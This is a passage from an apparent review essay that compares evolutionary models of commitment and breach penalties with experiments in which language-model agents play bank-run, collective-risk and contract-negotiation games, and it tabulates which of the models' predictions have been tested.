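At s = 0.05, the bank needs commitments for 8.5 units, and at s = 0.1, it needs 12.1. In effect, paying depositors to join raises the number who must participate from about seven to nine or thirteen. The joining payments in Han's model of institutional incentives didn't have this drawback because an outside institution funded them.

Early commitment was also associated with success. Runs in which more than 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. This fits the bank's threshold of 6.52 units, or 43% of deposits. The association may not be causal, because agents inclined to commit early may also be less inclined to withdraw.

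Results differed sharply between models, which the averages don't show. Coalitions saved the bank in all 25 runs with the five models from other developers, but in only one of ten runs with the two GPT-5.6 models. With five runs for each combination, the figures for single models are rough. One success in five, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%. But the gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, so a mechanism that works for one developer's models may fail for another's.

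Three features of the design limit what we can conclude from these results. The software enforces every commitment by blocking withdrawals, so no agent can commit and then cheat. Agents in the baseline also have less information, because agents can learn what others have promised only through the commitment mechanisms. Fu and colleagues did not test the effect of that information separately. Finally, compensated commitments were the only ones an agent couldn't leave early, so some agents may have turned them down regardless of the payment.

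The coalitions are also less self-organised than their name suggests. An empty group exists from the first round and any agent can join it, so no agent has to propose it or give up anything to set it up. This removes the dilemma at the centre of the evolutionary models.

### Do the agents adjust to incentives?

The evolutionary models predict what happens when payoffs change, for instance when δ rises above its threshold. These predictions apply to language models only if the models' behaviour changes with the payoffs, or if operators replace models that earn less. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested both possibilities in a game without agreements (*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 2026).

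Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, with ten games for each condition. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, or 20 per player, the players lose everything they have left with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing if p is below 0.5, and exactly 120 if p is above 0.5.

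With the standard prompt, which doesn't tell players what to aim for, four of the models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk at all and contributing was a pure waste. Huynh and colleagues then used neutral wording and told the agents that only their own payoff mattered:

| Model | Standard prompt, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
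|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the waste at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which of two strategies paid more, three of the models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk but went on contributing as before, so lack of understanding is not the whole explanation. Extreme caution could explain a contribution of 20 at a risk of p = 0.1, but not at p = 0.

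The agents in *CoopEval* responded much more strongly to incentives, and their payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.80 once they could write contracts. Those contracts made cooperation the best move in a short game with a stated goal, whereas the players in the pool game had to weigh a probability over ten rounds. A designer who sets δ just above the calculated threshold should therefore not assume an agent will notice the difference. The penalty may need to be clearly larger than the gain from cheating, and the agent's instructions should mention it.

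The models also adjusted poorly to their partners. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five programs that followed fixed rules, and it made the best possible response in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best response happened to be the equal share it usually contributed.

Results from mixed groups suggest that an agreement would be most useful in the last round. Qwen3-235B tends to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but groups with five copies of it and one of Qwen3-235B succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Among all failed mixed groups that contained Qwen3-235B, 92% would have reached the target if it had contributed 2 units instead of zero in the last round and the other players' moves had stayed the same. A deposit covering only the last payment might be enough, as it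 might for the catering customers.

Huynh and colleagues also used Han and colleagues' 2012 method, with the Fermi rule at β = 1 and rare mutations, to find which model would spread if operators copied those who earned more. The result depended on population size. In a single group of six, Qwen3-235B did best, because a player that contributes less always ends with more than the others in its group. At p = 0.9, the groups that selection produced reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. When 30 agents met in random groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A fake committer on the grid can spread for the same reason that Qwen3-235B did in the single group.

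Operators who compare their robots only with others on the same few streets could therefore end up copying the worst partner. Results pooled across a whole city would be a better guide.

### Which predictions have these experiments tested?

| Prediction of the evolutionary models | Status | What the experiments did |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments fail if the arrangement cost ε is too high | Untested | No agent gave up any payoff to propose an agreement |
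| Commitment free-riders displace proposers | Ruled out by design | Every agent drafted a contract, or the game supplied one |
| The breach payment δ must exceed the gain from cheating | Tested mainly at the extremes | Agents faced no penalty, or software carried out the agreement |
| Enough members must commit | Partly tested | Early commitment went with success, but nobody varied the threshold F |
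| The agent with the better role must compensate the other | Tested, with mixed results | Agents could pay each other but seldom found terms that benefited both |
| Strategies that earn more spread | Calculated from measured payoffs | Better-earning models spread in simulations, but single models adapted little |

The gap on ε is the most important because free-riding on the arrangement distinguishes these models from ordinary theories of punishment. Wyse and colleagues list both the cost of forming contracts and penalties for breaking them as future work. Language models use time and computing power on every message, but none of these experiments subtracts that cost from an agent's score.

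The table also shows why the contract results look so favourable. A contract that software carries out is equivalent to one with an unlimited δ that somebody always collects. *CoopEval* comes closest to testing an intermediate δ, because agents could draft payments that were too small and sometimes did. It reports how often the drafts were adequate but doesn't measure how cooperation changes as the payment rises past the threshold.

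If the contracts that language models write for themselves included a fixed fine for breach, honest agents would have to pay it in about one contract in ten. Sajja and colleagues calculated that even two parties that did their best would fulfil the negotiated catering contracts only 90% of the time on average, because of spoiled food, lost deliveries and price rises. None of the contracts had a clause for these events, and prompting agents to add one hardly improved the odds of fulfilment. An apology payment that keeps the contract going, as in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' model, might suit these agents better, but they did not have that option in any of the experiments.
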